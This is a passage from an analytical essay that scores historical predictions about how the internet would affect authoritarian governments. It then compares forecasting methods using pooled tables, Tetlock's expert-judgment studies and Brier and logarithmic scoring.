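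The predictions on both sides were more accurate for the small minority who care intensely about politics. This minority founded Five Star, funded insurgent candidates with small online donations and filled the extremist forums that Fitzpatrick had warned about. Vogels and colleagues cited research suggesting that YouTube's recommendations pushed viewers towards extreme political videos. But a 2023 study by Annie Chen and colleagues, which tracked what people watched, found that most viewers of extremist channels already subscribed to them or followed links from elsewhere, and had been resentful beforehand.

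A resentful minority can still do great harm. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany. When hostility to refugees on Facebook was high, attacks rose more in towns where more people used it, and this difference disappeared during local internet or Facebook outages. This suggests Fitzpatrick was right about what networks could do.

In 2023 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues published a review of 496 articles on digital media and democracy. On balance, the articles linked digital media with more political participation and knowledge, but also with lower trust in government, gains for populists and, in many studies, more polarisation. The benefits were clearer in new democracies and under authoritarian governments. Most of the articles report correlations, so they cannot show whether internet use caused these differences or whether people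 who already differed used the internet more.

### How the predictions score

The table above gives the marks for Dewar's inferences. Grossman has two entries because his predictions came from different kinds of reasoning. Margolis and Resnick get a middling mark because large companies and old parties came to dominate online politics in many countries, but populist outsiders gained more from mobile internet than their "politics as usual" view implied. Sunstein and Pariser were right about the direction of change, but both overestimated how isolated most people would become. The experts' forecast about institutions is marked on the same basis, because the change was weaker than they expected.

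| Prediction | Level of claim | Way of reasoning | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman, 1995: citizens will take a direct, daily part in government decisions | 4, type of government | Argument from properties | Failed |
| Grossman, 1995: manufacturing "grassroots" opinion will become a mainstream business | 2, political practice | Incentive analysis | Held up |
| Barlow, 1996: governments have no means of enforcing their laws online | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Argument from properties | Failed |
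| Margolis and Resnick, 2000: existing parties, groups and media will dominate politics online as they do offline | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Continuity prediction | Partly held up |
| Sunstein, 2001, and Pariser, 2011: people will hear mostly their own side and grow more extreme | 2, political practice | Argument from properties (Sunstein); incentive analysis (Pariser) | Partly held up |
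| 72% of experts, 2009–10: the internet will make institutions significantly more responsive by 2020 | 2, political practice | Expert survey | Partly held up |

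## The internet and authoritarian governments, from 1985 to today

Guriev and his colleagues found that mobile internet lowered people's approval of their governments only where the state did not censor it. In the 1980s and 1990s, many Western politicians thought such censorship could not last. They argued that a government would ruin its economy if it censored computer networks and lose control of its people if it did not.

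### The dictator's dilemma

George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, argued in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 1985 that communist governments would have to open their societies or fall further behind the West. He called this "an agonizing choice" in a Paris speech the next year, *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*. He told his audience that communist governments kept photocopiers under lock and key, and that Muscovites paid up to 300 roubles, about $450, for a videotape smuggled from the West. Communist leaders feared losing control of what people read and watched, as well as falling behind in computing. Shultz thought they were right on both counts, since future science would depend on open access to data. He named China, which had begun to free its economy, as a test.

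Later writers called this the dictator's dilemma. It exists only if four things are true:

1. A modern economy needs computers and networks, so rulers who want growth must let them in.
2. Networks give citizens access to information that the state would rather hide.
3. Citizens want political information and will act on it.
4. The state cannot keep the commercial uses of a network while stopping the political ones.

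Shultz was more careful than some who followed him. He called information "intrinsically neutral" and warned free countries not to underestimate how others might use the new technology for repression. Reagan left out such qualifications. In June 1989, less than two weeks after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, the former president gave a lecture (*Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London*, 1989) in which he spoke of an irrepressible march towards democracy. He said, "The Goliath of totalitarianism will be brought down by the David of the microchip."

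In March 2000 President Bill Clinton wanted Congress to make normal trade relations with China permanent. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, said that in the new century liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem", and that China's attempt to control the internet was "sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". He also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". He had a reason to promise political change, because he was trying to win over people who objected to China's human rights record. But he acknowledged that trade did not guarantee reform. A week earlier, according to *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had said "Of course we don't" in answer to his own question about whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years.

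### Why the argument looked strong after 1989

The Berlin Wall opened five months after Reagan's speech, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. Many people concluded that communist governments fell because they could not control electronic information. In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, Kalathil and Boas (2003) trace the later faith in the internet partly to this conclusion and partly to the libertarian views of early users such as John Perry Barlow.

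Hardly anyone in eastern Europe had a networked computer in 1989. Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, later became one of the best-known optimists about the internet, but he did not credit communication with the collapse of communism there. Shirky (2011) points out in *The Political Power of Social Media* that the Soviet Union sold oil to buy wheat, and that oil became cheap while wheat became expensive. Moscow then needed Western loans, and sending troops into neighbouring countries would have put those loans at risk. Photocopied pamphlets and West German broadcasts helped people take power from governments that were already weak.

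*Democracy and Network Interconnectivity* (Kedzie, 1995) also found statistical evidence linking email to democracy. Christopher Kedzie, who worked at RAND, scored each country from 0 to 16 by how many computers per person it had on the four main networks that carried email. He then compared the scores with ratings of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American pro-democracy organisation. Across 140 countries, each extra point was associated with a democracy rating about 5% higher, and email predicted democracy better than income or schooling did. Kedzie concluded that governments that suppressed the technology put economic growth at risk. He expanded the work into a book, *Communication and Democracy*, in 1997.

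Rich countries tend to have both more computers and more democracy, so wealth may explain the link between them. Kedzie used literacy and telephone lines as instrumental variables to try to rule out this explanation and the possibility that democracy led to more networks. But literate people with telephones can organise politically without email, so these variables do not isolate its effect. His data also came from 1993, when few poor countries had networks worth measuring. Pippa Norris, a political scientist, repeated the comparison for 179 countries with later figures and found the same link, but it disappeared once she allowed for economic development.

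### Eight regimes

Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas, then at the Carnegie Endowment, were among the first to study how authoritarian governments used the internet. In *Internet and State Control in Authoritarian Regimes* (2001), they argued that these governments' methods of control might keep working in the short to medium term, and left the long term open. Their 2003 book covered China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt.

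The internet's effect on authoritarian governments depended partly on who used it in each country and for what. Dissidents wrote to supporters abroad, which could hurt the regime. But ministries put services online, which could make people more satisfied with it, and foreign investors often cooperated with the government on its terms. China encouraged companies to spread the internet quickly while it filtered and monitored what people did online. Cuba rationed access. Both approaches were workable, and the internet did not force either government to abandon its approach.

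Six of the eight countries that Kalathil and Boas studied still have the same ruling party or family in 2026. Burma's generals began to share power in 2011, when very few Burmese were online, and took it back in a coup ten years later. Egypt's president fell in 2011 after protests that people organised partly on Facebook. By Kalathil and Boas's account, Egypt was the only one of the eight that had placed no real restrictions on the internet.

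### Gladwell, Shirky and Morozov

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell started the best-known argument on the subject in the *New Yorker* in October 2010, when he compared online activists with the four black students who began the sit-ins against segregation in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. The Wilson Quarterly's *Tweeting Toward Freedom?* (2011) summarises his case. The four students lived in one dormitory, and their friendship gave them the courage to risk violence. Gladwell argued that Facebook connects people who barely know each other, which helps spread news but does not provide discipline, strategy or leadership. More than a million people had joined a Facebook page about the killings in Darfur, but few had done anything more.

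Shirky replied that Gladwell was right about half-hearted people but that this mattered little, because committed people could use the same tools. In Manila in January 2001, text messages had helped to bring over a million people into the streets within days, and President Joseph Estrada lost office. Shirky also listed failures in Belarus in 2006, Iran in 2009 and Thailand in 2010. He expected the tools to help democracy on balance, as the printing press had, mostly by strengthening civil society over "years and decades". Gladwell asked whether any earlier revolution had failed for lack of better communications.

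Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, spent about three years training bloggers in the former Soviet Union and came away disillusioned. In *The Net Delusion*, a talk with Joanne Myers (2011), he described how Iran's state news agencies had posted protesters' own photographs with the faces circled in red and asked readers to identify them. He predicted that governments would escape the dictator's dilemma by customising censorship, using software that would examine each user's friends and reading habits, then let an investment banker see everything and a human rights activist almost nothing. He also expected governments to promote domestic rivals to Facebook and Google, which would be easier to pressure. In his book, as quoted by openDemocracy, he went further and wrote that the internet "empowers the strong and disempowers the weak". Times Higher Education's *The Net Delusion* found that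 claim scarcely more convincing than the optimism he was attacking.

Morozov gave his talk on 25 January 2011, the day the protests began in Cairo. Tunisia's president had fled eleven days earlier, and Hosni Mubarak resigned in Egypt on 11 February. The Nation's *Can Egypt's Internet Movement Be Exported?* reports Morozov's answer that Mubarak had barely tried to control the web beyond beating up bloggers. The government shut down the internet two days into the uprising, after the crowds had formed. In an afterword reprinted in Gizmodo's *Stop pretending that social media will democratize the world*, Morozov later conceded that technology had played an important part in mobilising people, but only because political and social conditions favoured them.

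Research on Egypt mostly fits this middle position. *The Egyptian Experience* (2011) stresses that social media and satellite television worked together, and that online politics meant little without politics in the street. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson interviewed about 1,050 participants in the Cairo protests. Nearly half had first heard of the protests face to face and a little over a quarter on Facebook, but social media users were much more likely to have come on the first day, when it was most dangerous.

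In March 2011, Shirky's *Realism, Idealism and Social Media* correctly predicted that most autocracies would survive the wave of protest. Rulers also fell in Libya and Yemen, but both countries slid into civil war, as did Syria. Tunisia was a democracy for about ten years, until its president suspended parliament in 2021 and began to rule by decree. In Egypt the Muslim Brotherhood, a disciplined organisation founded in 1928, won the first free elections, and the army overthrew it in 2013. The young people who had filled Tahrir Square had no party to vote for. This is close to what Gladwell's argument implied, although he had not expected people who met through Facebook to risk being shot.

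### Where the argument broke

Authoritarian rulers did let the networks in, as Shultz thought they would have to. Espen Rød and Nils Weidmann (2015) examined which autocracies adopted and expanded the internet between 1993 and 2010. The regimes most determined to control public debate were more likely to adopt it, which suggests that they did not see it mainly as a threat. Rød and Weidmann also found no sign of movement towards democracy in countries with more internet users. Their comparison of countries cannot establish cause, for the same reason that Kedzie's could not.

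China had nine million internet addresses when Clinton spoke and has more than 1.1 billion users now. Its output per person rose from about $1,000 in 2000 to about $13,000 in 2024. China blocks many foreign news sites and most large foreign social networks. This may have hurt the economy, but it has not ruined it, as Kedzie's argument implied it would.

Access was therefore incomplete, but giving people access would not have been enough. East Germany is a good test because most people there could watch West German television, except in places too far from the transmitters, chiefly the area around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) used this difference in reception and surveys of young East Germans from the regime's last years to estimate how Western television affected viewers. Those who could watch were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government. Applications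 to leave the country were more common where people could not watch. Viewers mostly chose entertainment, which apparently made a dull life easier to bear.

Morozov used this finding in his talk and added that people without Western television had protested more. But a 2011 study by Kern found that the protests of 1989 spread neither faster nor slower where people could watch Western television.

To test demand for uncensored information, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017 and gave some of them, chosen at random, free software for getting past the censors. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also sent some students newsletters for four months and paid them small amounts for answering quizzes about stories in the foreign press.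 These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They came to trust the government less and grew more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, and more of them planned to leave the country. They passed on little of what they had learned, even to their roommates.

Demand was low because the students didn't know what they were missing, partly as a result of censorship, and not because they would have found the news dull or unconvincing. This makes it hard to blame the failure of Shultz's argument on citizens' apathy alone.

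Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from almost 1,400 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, then checked which ones disappeared. About 13% did. Posts that insulted leaders or criticised policy were no more likely to be deleted than others. Censors targeted posts about events that could bring a crowd together, whether they praised or attacked the government. The team confirmed the pattern in 2014 by writing its own posts and submitting them at random to 100 sites. The original posts date from 2011, and China has since become less tolerant of plain criticism. The researchers also estimated that people working for the government write about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of these praise China or change the subject, whereas Nazi radio tried to convert its listeners.

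Russia's experience shows that censors had reason to worry about the internet. In March 2011 Shirky disputed the journalist Andrei Soldatov's observation that Russia's 40 million internet users showed little interest in politics. He replied that Tunisians had shown little interest either until December 2010, and that people who use the internet for fun can become political very quickly. In December 2011 tens of thousands of Russians protested against a rigged parliamentary election.

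Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) measured how much of this was due to VK, Russia's largest social network. Cities with many VK users might have protested anyway because they were younger or richer. But Pavel Durov launched VK among his fellow students in St Petersburg, who invited friends from home, so it spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in his years there. The economists compared these cities with ones that had sent students there a few years before or after. A 10% increase in VK's reach raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. Cities with more VK users had not been more hostile to the government beforehand, and if anything they supported it more. VK made protests easier to organise rather than turning people against the government.

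The state then moved against VK. Durov said in 2014 that he had refused to hand over data on Ukrainian protesters. He lost control of the company to owners friendly to the Kremlin and left Russia. In 2025 the government made sellers install Max, a messaging app built by VK, on every new phone. Max is the kind of domestic alternative Morozov had described. The individually tailored censorship he also described has been slower to arrive. Iran comes closest, having given some officials and journalists SIM cards with an unfiltered connection, but it sorts people by job and loyalty rather than reading habits.

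The predictions failed mainly because they assumed that the state could not adapt. Low demand and the blocking of foreign sites helped rulers, but the students in Beijing and the protesters in Russia show that a network can change people's opinions and bring them into the street. Shultz and Clinton treated the rulers' choice as all or nothing, but rulers found that they could allow shopping, games and a good deal of complaint and concentrate on controlling the few uses that threatened them.

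### Shutdowns and Discord servers

Freedom House has scored countries' internet freedom for more than fifteen years, based on factors including blocked sites, arrests and surveillance. Its *Freedom on the Net 2025* reported the fifteenth yearly decline in a row. Conditions worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it covered and improved in 17. China and Myanmar (Burma) shared the lowest score, 9 out of 100. These scores measure government control of the internet, which Clinton's joke about Jell-O predicted would be difficult. They provide little evidence of how the internet affects governments. A later section covers how artificial intelligence adds to censorship and surveillance.

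Protest has become more common but less successful. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who keeps records of mass movements, found in 2020 that more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in every decade from the 1960s to about 2010, but fewer than 34% have succeeded since. Chenoweth thinks one reason is that online organising produces large demonstrations quickly, without the planning needed to sustain strikes or win over officials. Governments have also learned from one another, so it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to online organising.

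Nepal's uprising of September 2025 appears to support the optimists' predictions. On 4 September the government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, for failing to register with it. Young people were already sharing videos of politicians' children showing off their wealth. On 8 September police killed 19 protesters, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day. More than 70 people died in all. Tens of thousands joined a server on the chat service Discord, where they debated who should lead an interim government and settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She took office on 12 September. A party founded four years earlier won a large majority in the March 2026 elections.

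But Nepal had an elected government and a fairly free press, so it doesn't test the dictator's dilemma. It is better evidence for the "cute cat theory" of Harvard researcher Ethan Zuckerman, which Shirky had cited in 2011. A state can block an activists' website with little backlash, but if it blocks the place where everybody shares pictures of cats, it angers people who had no interest in politics. China avoids this by giving its citizens Chinese apps to use instead. Nepal had no substitutes for the platforms it blocked.

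Where rulers were harsher, the outcome of protests depended heavily on whether soldiers would keep shooting. Bangladesh's government cut off the internet in July 2024 during student protests, and its forces killed as many as 1,400 people, by a United Nations estimate. The army then declined to keep shooting, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in August. In January 2026, Iran cut off nearly all its citizens from the internet as protests over the collapsing currency spread. Its forces obeyed orders and killed thousands, and the government stayed in power.

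### How the predictions score

Shultz's prediction is rated "partly held up" because the Soviet bloc did fall behind, open up and collapse, but it is doubtful how much information technology contributed, and China later avoided the choice he described. Reagan and Clinton share an entry, and their prediction failed. Microchips had little to do with the fall of governments soon after Reagan spoke, and China's government did not loosen its hold. Shirky correctly forecast that most autocracies would survive 2011, but most informed people would have said the same, so the table rates his larger claim instead. Gladwell underestimated how much loosely connected people would risk, but was largely right about what they would lack afterwards.

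| Prediction | Level of claim | Way of reasoning | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shultz, 1985: closed states must open their societies or fall further behind | 4, type of government | Incentive analysis | Partly held up |
| Reagan, 1989, and Clinton, 2000: microchips and networks will break authoritarian control | 4, type of government | Argument from properties | Failed |
| Kalathil and Boas, 2001–03: authoritarian states can keep control of the internet in the short to medium term | 4, type of government | Incentive analysis | Held up |
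| Gladwell, 2010: movements built on online ties will lack the discipline and strategy to succeed | 3, who takes part and who holds power | Argument from properties | Partly held up |
| Shirky, 2011: over decades, social media will be a net gain for democracy, as printing was | 4, type of government | Argument by analogy | Cannot be scored |
| Morozov, 2011: governments will escape the dilemma by tailoring censorship to each user and promoting domestic platforms | 2, political practice | Incentive analysis | Partly held up |

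## Which ways of reasoning held up

The tables for printing, the telegraph and telephone, radio, television and the internet contain 35 predictions, dating from 1468 to 2011. Six held up, 12 partly held up, 13 failed and four cannot be scored.

### The pooled marks

Two entries combine forecasters who reached one conclusion by different routes (Sunstein with Pariser, and Toffler with Naisbitt). They have their own row.

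| Way of reasoning | Held up | Partly held up | Failed | Cannot be scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from properties | 2 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 19 |
| Incentive analysis | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Argument by analogy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Continuity prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert survey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two routes in one entry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 6 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 35 |

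The count leaves out Dewar's five inferences from printing, which are in a separate table. If they were included, argument by analogy would have two predictions that held up, one that partly did, one that failed and three without a verdict.

| Level of claim | Held up | Partly held up | Failed | Cannot be scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cost and reach | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, political practice | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
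| 3, who takes part and who holds power | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4, type of government, war and peace | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 13 |

A prediction is rated "held up" or "partly held up" only if events went in the predicted direction, so the two columns together show how often forecasters got the direction right. They were right on all three predictions about cost and reach (level 1), six of seven about political practice (level 2), seven of ten about participation and power (level 3), and two of eleven about governments, war and peace (level 4). Accuracy falls from level 1 to level 4, but most of the drop comes between levels 3 and 4, and three predictions are too few to say much about level 1.

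Kalathil and Boas made the only level 4 prediction that held up in full, which was that authoritarian governments would keep control of the internet for the time being. Nobody in the sample who predicted that a medium would transform governments or end wars was fully right, though Shultz came closest. Low-level claims could fail too, such as Cantril and Allport's claim that emotional speeches would work less well on radio.

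Arguments from a technology's properties got the direction right in five of 17 cases, against 13 of 14 for everything else. The two that held up in full were both short. Bennett argued that faster news would make people more interested in public affairs, and Sarnoff argued that pictures would make candidates' looks matter more. Briggs and Maverick's 1858 argument had more steps: fast messages would lead to shared thoughts, then to understanding, and then to peace. Their prediction depended on every step, and the step from understanding to peace failed.

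The difference in levels explains part of the gap between the two methods, but not all of it. Nine of the 19 arguments from properties are about governments, war and peace, where eight failed and the other has no verdict. At the lower levels, these arguments got the direction right in five of nine cases. Incentive analysis got it right in all seven cases at those levels and in both cases at level 4.

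Incentive analysis got the direction right nine times out of nine. If the same marks were assigned at random among the 26 scored predictions based on either incentive analysis or arguments from properties, a gap between the two groups as large as the one observed would appear less than once in a thousand tries. But only three of the nine held up in full, against two of the 17 arguments from properties, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in five. The sample therefore supports the modest claim that people who asked who would own, pay for and use a medium were seldom badly wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that they were exactly right.

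### Reasons to distrust the gap

Those odds assume 26 independent predictions drawn at random, but these predictions were neither independent nor randomly drawn. Seven of the 12 failed arguments from properties (Plattes, Condorcet, Bennett with Mann, Briggs and Maverick, Carty, Cantril and Allport on fascism, and Reagan with Clinton) are versions of one idea, that people who can communicate freely will live in freedom or peace, so they are closer to one mistake than to seven.

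Anyone who sorts predictions by their reasoning also knows how they turned out, and this can bias the sorting. Most forecasters gave either several reasons or hardly any, so a sorter may be quicker to notice an argument about owners and profits in a prediction that came true. Shultz, for example, argued both from what communist rulers wanted and from the nature of computing, so someone could reasonably classify his prediction as an argument from the technology's properties.

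The tables leave out some incentive analyses that failed. Herbert Hoover thought direct advertising would kill radio because listeners would not put up with it. William Preece thought Britain had too many errand boys to need the telephone. Historians have had less reason to repeat these predictions because they are less quotable than promises of world peace.

Three of the ten incentive analyses came from forecasters who had power over the outcome. Sarnoff's company sold the radios, Hadamovsky ran the German programmes, and Jarres belonged to the government that introduced the controls he wanted. Their forecasts may have succeeded as much because of their positions as because of their reasoning.

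### Samples that other people drew

Other researchers have scored predictions that they collected for different purposes, which makes their results a useful check.

Wise compared Americans' predictions from 1890 to 1940 with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the specific subject did not help. He also found that effects are harder to predict than inventions, which is consistent with the fall in accuracy from level 1 to level 4. His sample covered technology in general and only one country, and he was generous to the forecasters in counting predictions "in the process of fulfilment" as successes.

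Albright averaged eight experts' ratings of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecast innovations and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was "Okay" or better. About 45% were accurate. When he divided the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. The experts gave high ratings to cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and low ratings to human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives.

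Trend extrapolation worked for computers and communications equipment, Albright argues, because by 1967 they were steadily getting better and cheaper, and falling costs let more people experiment and improve them further. The method works while that continues, but it misled people in other fields. According to Kay's *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), anyone in 1966 who had extended the recent pace of change in transport, materials and medicines would have expected far more than happened.

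Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. Muehlhauser notes that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. He rejects the kinder reading that they meant only that each innovation was fairly likely, because they listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately and put those at even odds, give or take a factor of five.

The 80% figure in Albright's study is about whether equipment would exist, so it belongs at level 1. The study gives no reason for confidence in claims about what computers will do to politics.

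Results from smaller samples vary widely. Center for Inquiry (1997) compared experts with psychics and found that the experts were right or partly right 35% of the time and the psychics 14%. The writer Isaac Asimov got none right. About 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. But Wells is famous for his foresight, so his record is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

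Dan Luu, a software engineer, came closest to asking which ways of reasoning work. He graded well-known futurists from Wikipedia's list and found poor records throughout. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential growth to continue almost everywhere, was right 7% of the time. The worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely knew and did not study their earlier mistakes. Luu judged Toffler's and Naisbitt's predictions mostly too vague to score, but noticed that Toffler often declared a trend important just as it was about to stop. The better forecasters knew their subject deeply or made very cautious predictions. Luu chose these forecasters from memory because the list had no good ones, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

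### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of the problems of old predictions by collecting new ones and waiting to see whether they came true. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The experts typically rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing strength, holding steady or gaining strength.

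Tetlock scored the answers on two measures, which Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. Calibration measures whether events that a forecaster rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who always gives the average frequency is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

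Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than chance and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy, while their qualifications and political ideology made no real difference. "Hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea and were very sure of it, did worse than chance. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and often said "maybe", beat chance and sometimes the simple rule. Collins reports that when events surprised the experts, foxes moved their opinions by about 59% of the amount that the laws of probability required, and hedgehogs by about 19%.

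The argument that a technology favours peace because it crosses borders is typical of Tetlock's hedgehogs, who reason from one big idea. This may partly explain why arguments from a technology's properties did badly in the pooled tables. But nobody has measured how flexible Briggs, Carty or Reagan was in their thinking, and foxes, who draw on many ideas, can argue from properties too. Tetlock's questions were also mostly about the next five years, and they concerned elections, economies and wars rather than the effects of a technology.

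Some of his questions had longer deadlines, the last of which passed in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for border changes.

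Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Average Brier score, all horizons | Specialists in the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
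| Which countries will become declared nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Which borders will change | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons. Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat both a forecast of no change and one that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders they had no advantage, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with time. So experts can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, depending on the subject.

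The evidence is limited. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so forecasters had to round small risks, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly and admit to "loading the methodological dice" in favour of finding some skill.

Still, their nuclear result resembles Albright's on computing, because in both cases forecasters could see a slow cause already at work, whether a weapons programme or a falling price. Owners' interests may give forecasters who reason from incentives a similarly steady cause, since a company that earns its money from advertising this year will probably do so next year. Pool's best telephone forecasters had also considered who would pay.

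*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two were related to accuracy. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than those made with qualitative methods, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Nearly every prediction in the pooled tables is qualitative and was made decades ahead.

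### The case against keeping score

Muehlhauser found it very difficult to learn from old long-range forecasts, partly because of vague wording and partly because hardly anyone had planned to check the results, which left forecasters little incentive to be accurate. Even where one method did better than another, the difference might have come from the forecasters or their topics, because nobody had assigned methods at random. Muehlhauser commissioned a study by Mullins of at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but its results were hard to learn from too.

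Two further objections apply especially to politics. A forecaster can make a prediction come true, as Theodore Vail did by building the national telephone system he had forecast. The result may also depend on a choice that could have gone differently. If a few politicians had made a different bargain in January 1933, German radio might have gone on opposing the Nazis, and Cantril and Allport's faith in radio would look wiser. Gardner and Tetlock add that people in a crisis are trying to predict each other. An Egyptian deciding whether to join a protest in 2011 had to guess how many others would come and whether the soldiers would shoot.

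These are good reasons to put little weight on any single score, but weaker reasons not to score at all. A scorer can leave vague predictions unscored, although the vaguest forecasters then avoid being judged. A self-fulfilling prediction is still true, and the scorer can note who had the power to fulfil it.

Forecasts are harder to judge when the outcome depended on policy choices, but many of these forecasters were making claims about policy. Barlow said that governments had no means of enforcing their laws online, and Clinton joked that China would find the internet impossible to control. The fact that governments later chose to control it doesn't excuse either forecast. It could excuse Pool's, because he had said that only "political errors" would make the new networks less free than print.

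Tetlock and colleagues tested their conclusion against a doubtful outcome by rescoring their nuclear forecasts as if Iran, which came close to acquiring a weapon, had done so. The specialists' lead grew slightly. The pooled marks can be tested in a similar way. Plattes and Condorcet could move up to "partly held up", since Plattes was roughly right about England and Condorcet might look better if allowed two centuries. Shultz and Johnson could move down to "failed", because the role of computers in the Soviet collapse and the harm done by the telegraph companies are both doubtful. Arguments from properties would then have the direction right in seven of 17 cases and incentive analysis in seven of nine, a considerably smaller gap than before.

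Without scores, people would judge a prediction by how convincing it sounds. Peace by cable sounded convincing in 1858.

### Optimists and pessimists

The predictions can also be sorted by whether the forecaster welcomed or feared the change. Hadamovsky counts as welcoming it because he wanted radio to form a single national will.

| Forecaster's attitude | Held up | Partly held up | Failed | Cannot be scored | Total |
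|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcomed the change | 1 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 21 |
| Feared it | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Neither, or unclear | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Pessimists look much more accurate than optimists, but they also made different kinds of predictions. Eleven of the 21 hopeful predictions, but none of the eight warnings, are about the type of government or war and peace, where nearly all predictions failed. Six of the warnings rest entirely on analysis of incentives. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether pessimism itself helps or whether pessimists happened to ask about money and ownership.

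The scoring method also slightly favours warnings. Some harm nearly always occurs, so a vague warning is scored "partly held up". A warning that people acted on, like Jarres's, is not scored, while a hopeful prediction that did not come true is scored as a failure.

Pessimistic predictions have failed badly in other fields. In 1974, after the oil shock, *U.S. News and World Report* warned that Americans faced "a doomsday future" unless a massive effort on energy began at once. According to City Journal's *Can't See for Miles*, forecasts of the time included severe shortages of natural gas and the end of the internal-combustion engine before 2000. The pessimistic prediction that microtargeting would decide elections also failed.

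The forecasters who were neither hopeful nor fearful did best, and four of their six predictions held up in full. Bell and Sarnoff were planning or describing a business, and Kalathil and Boas were studying what eight governments did. Most of their claims were modest, which probably explains their success as much as their detachment does.

### Continuity and the Reformation

Tetlock found that a rule predicting more of the same beat the average expert. The economist Bryan Caplan, one of Luu's few accurate forecasters, got everything right by making very conservative predictions and betting against bolder ones. But Wise found that predictions of no change were no more or less accurate than predictions of change. The pooled tables contain little evidence on this question because Margolis and Resnick's is their only prediction of continuity, although Kalathil and Boas's comes close.

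Predicting continuity is safe in most years and badly wrong in a few. A cardinal in 1510 could have made a good case that the Church would absorb the printing press, though no such forecast survives. The Church was among the printers' best customers, and earlier protests had faded or stayed local. He would have been right about Italy and Spain but wrong about much of the Holy Roman Empire, where Rubin's estimates suggest that presses made a real difference. His forecast would count as a failure because printing helped cause a large change he had ruled out. It would be only one result among many, even though it missed the Reformation, the largest political upheaval of printing's first century.

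An invented example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose ten protest movements trouble the Church and only the tenth, Luther's, splits it. A continuity forecaster gives each movement a 1% chance of splitting the Church, and a cautious one gives each 10%. The logarithmic score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

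| Total score | Continuity forecaster (1%) | Cautious forecaster (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, after nine movements | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Brier, after all ten | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic, after nine movements | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Logarithmic, after all ten | 4.70 | 3.25 |

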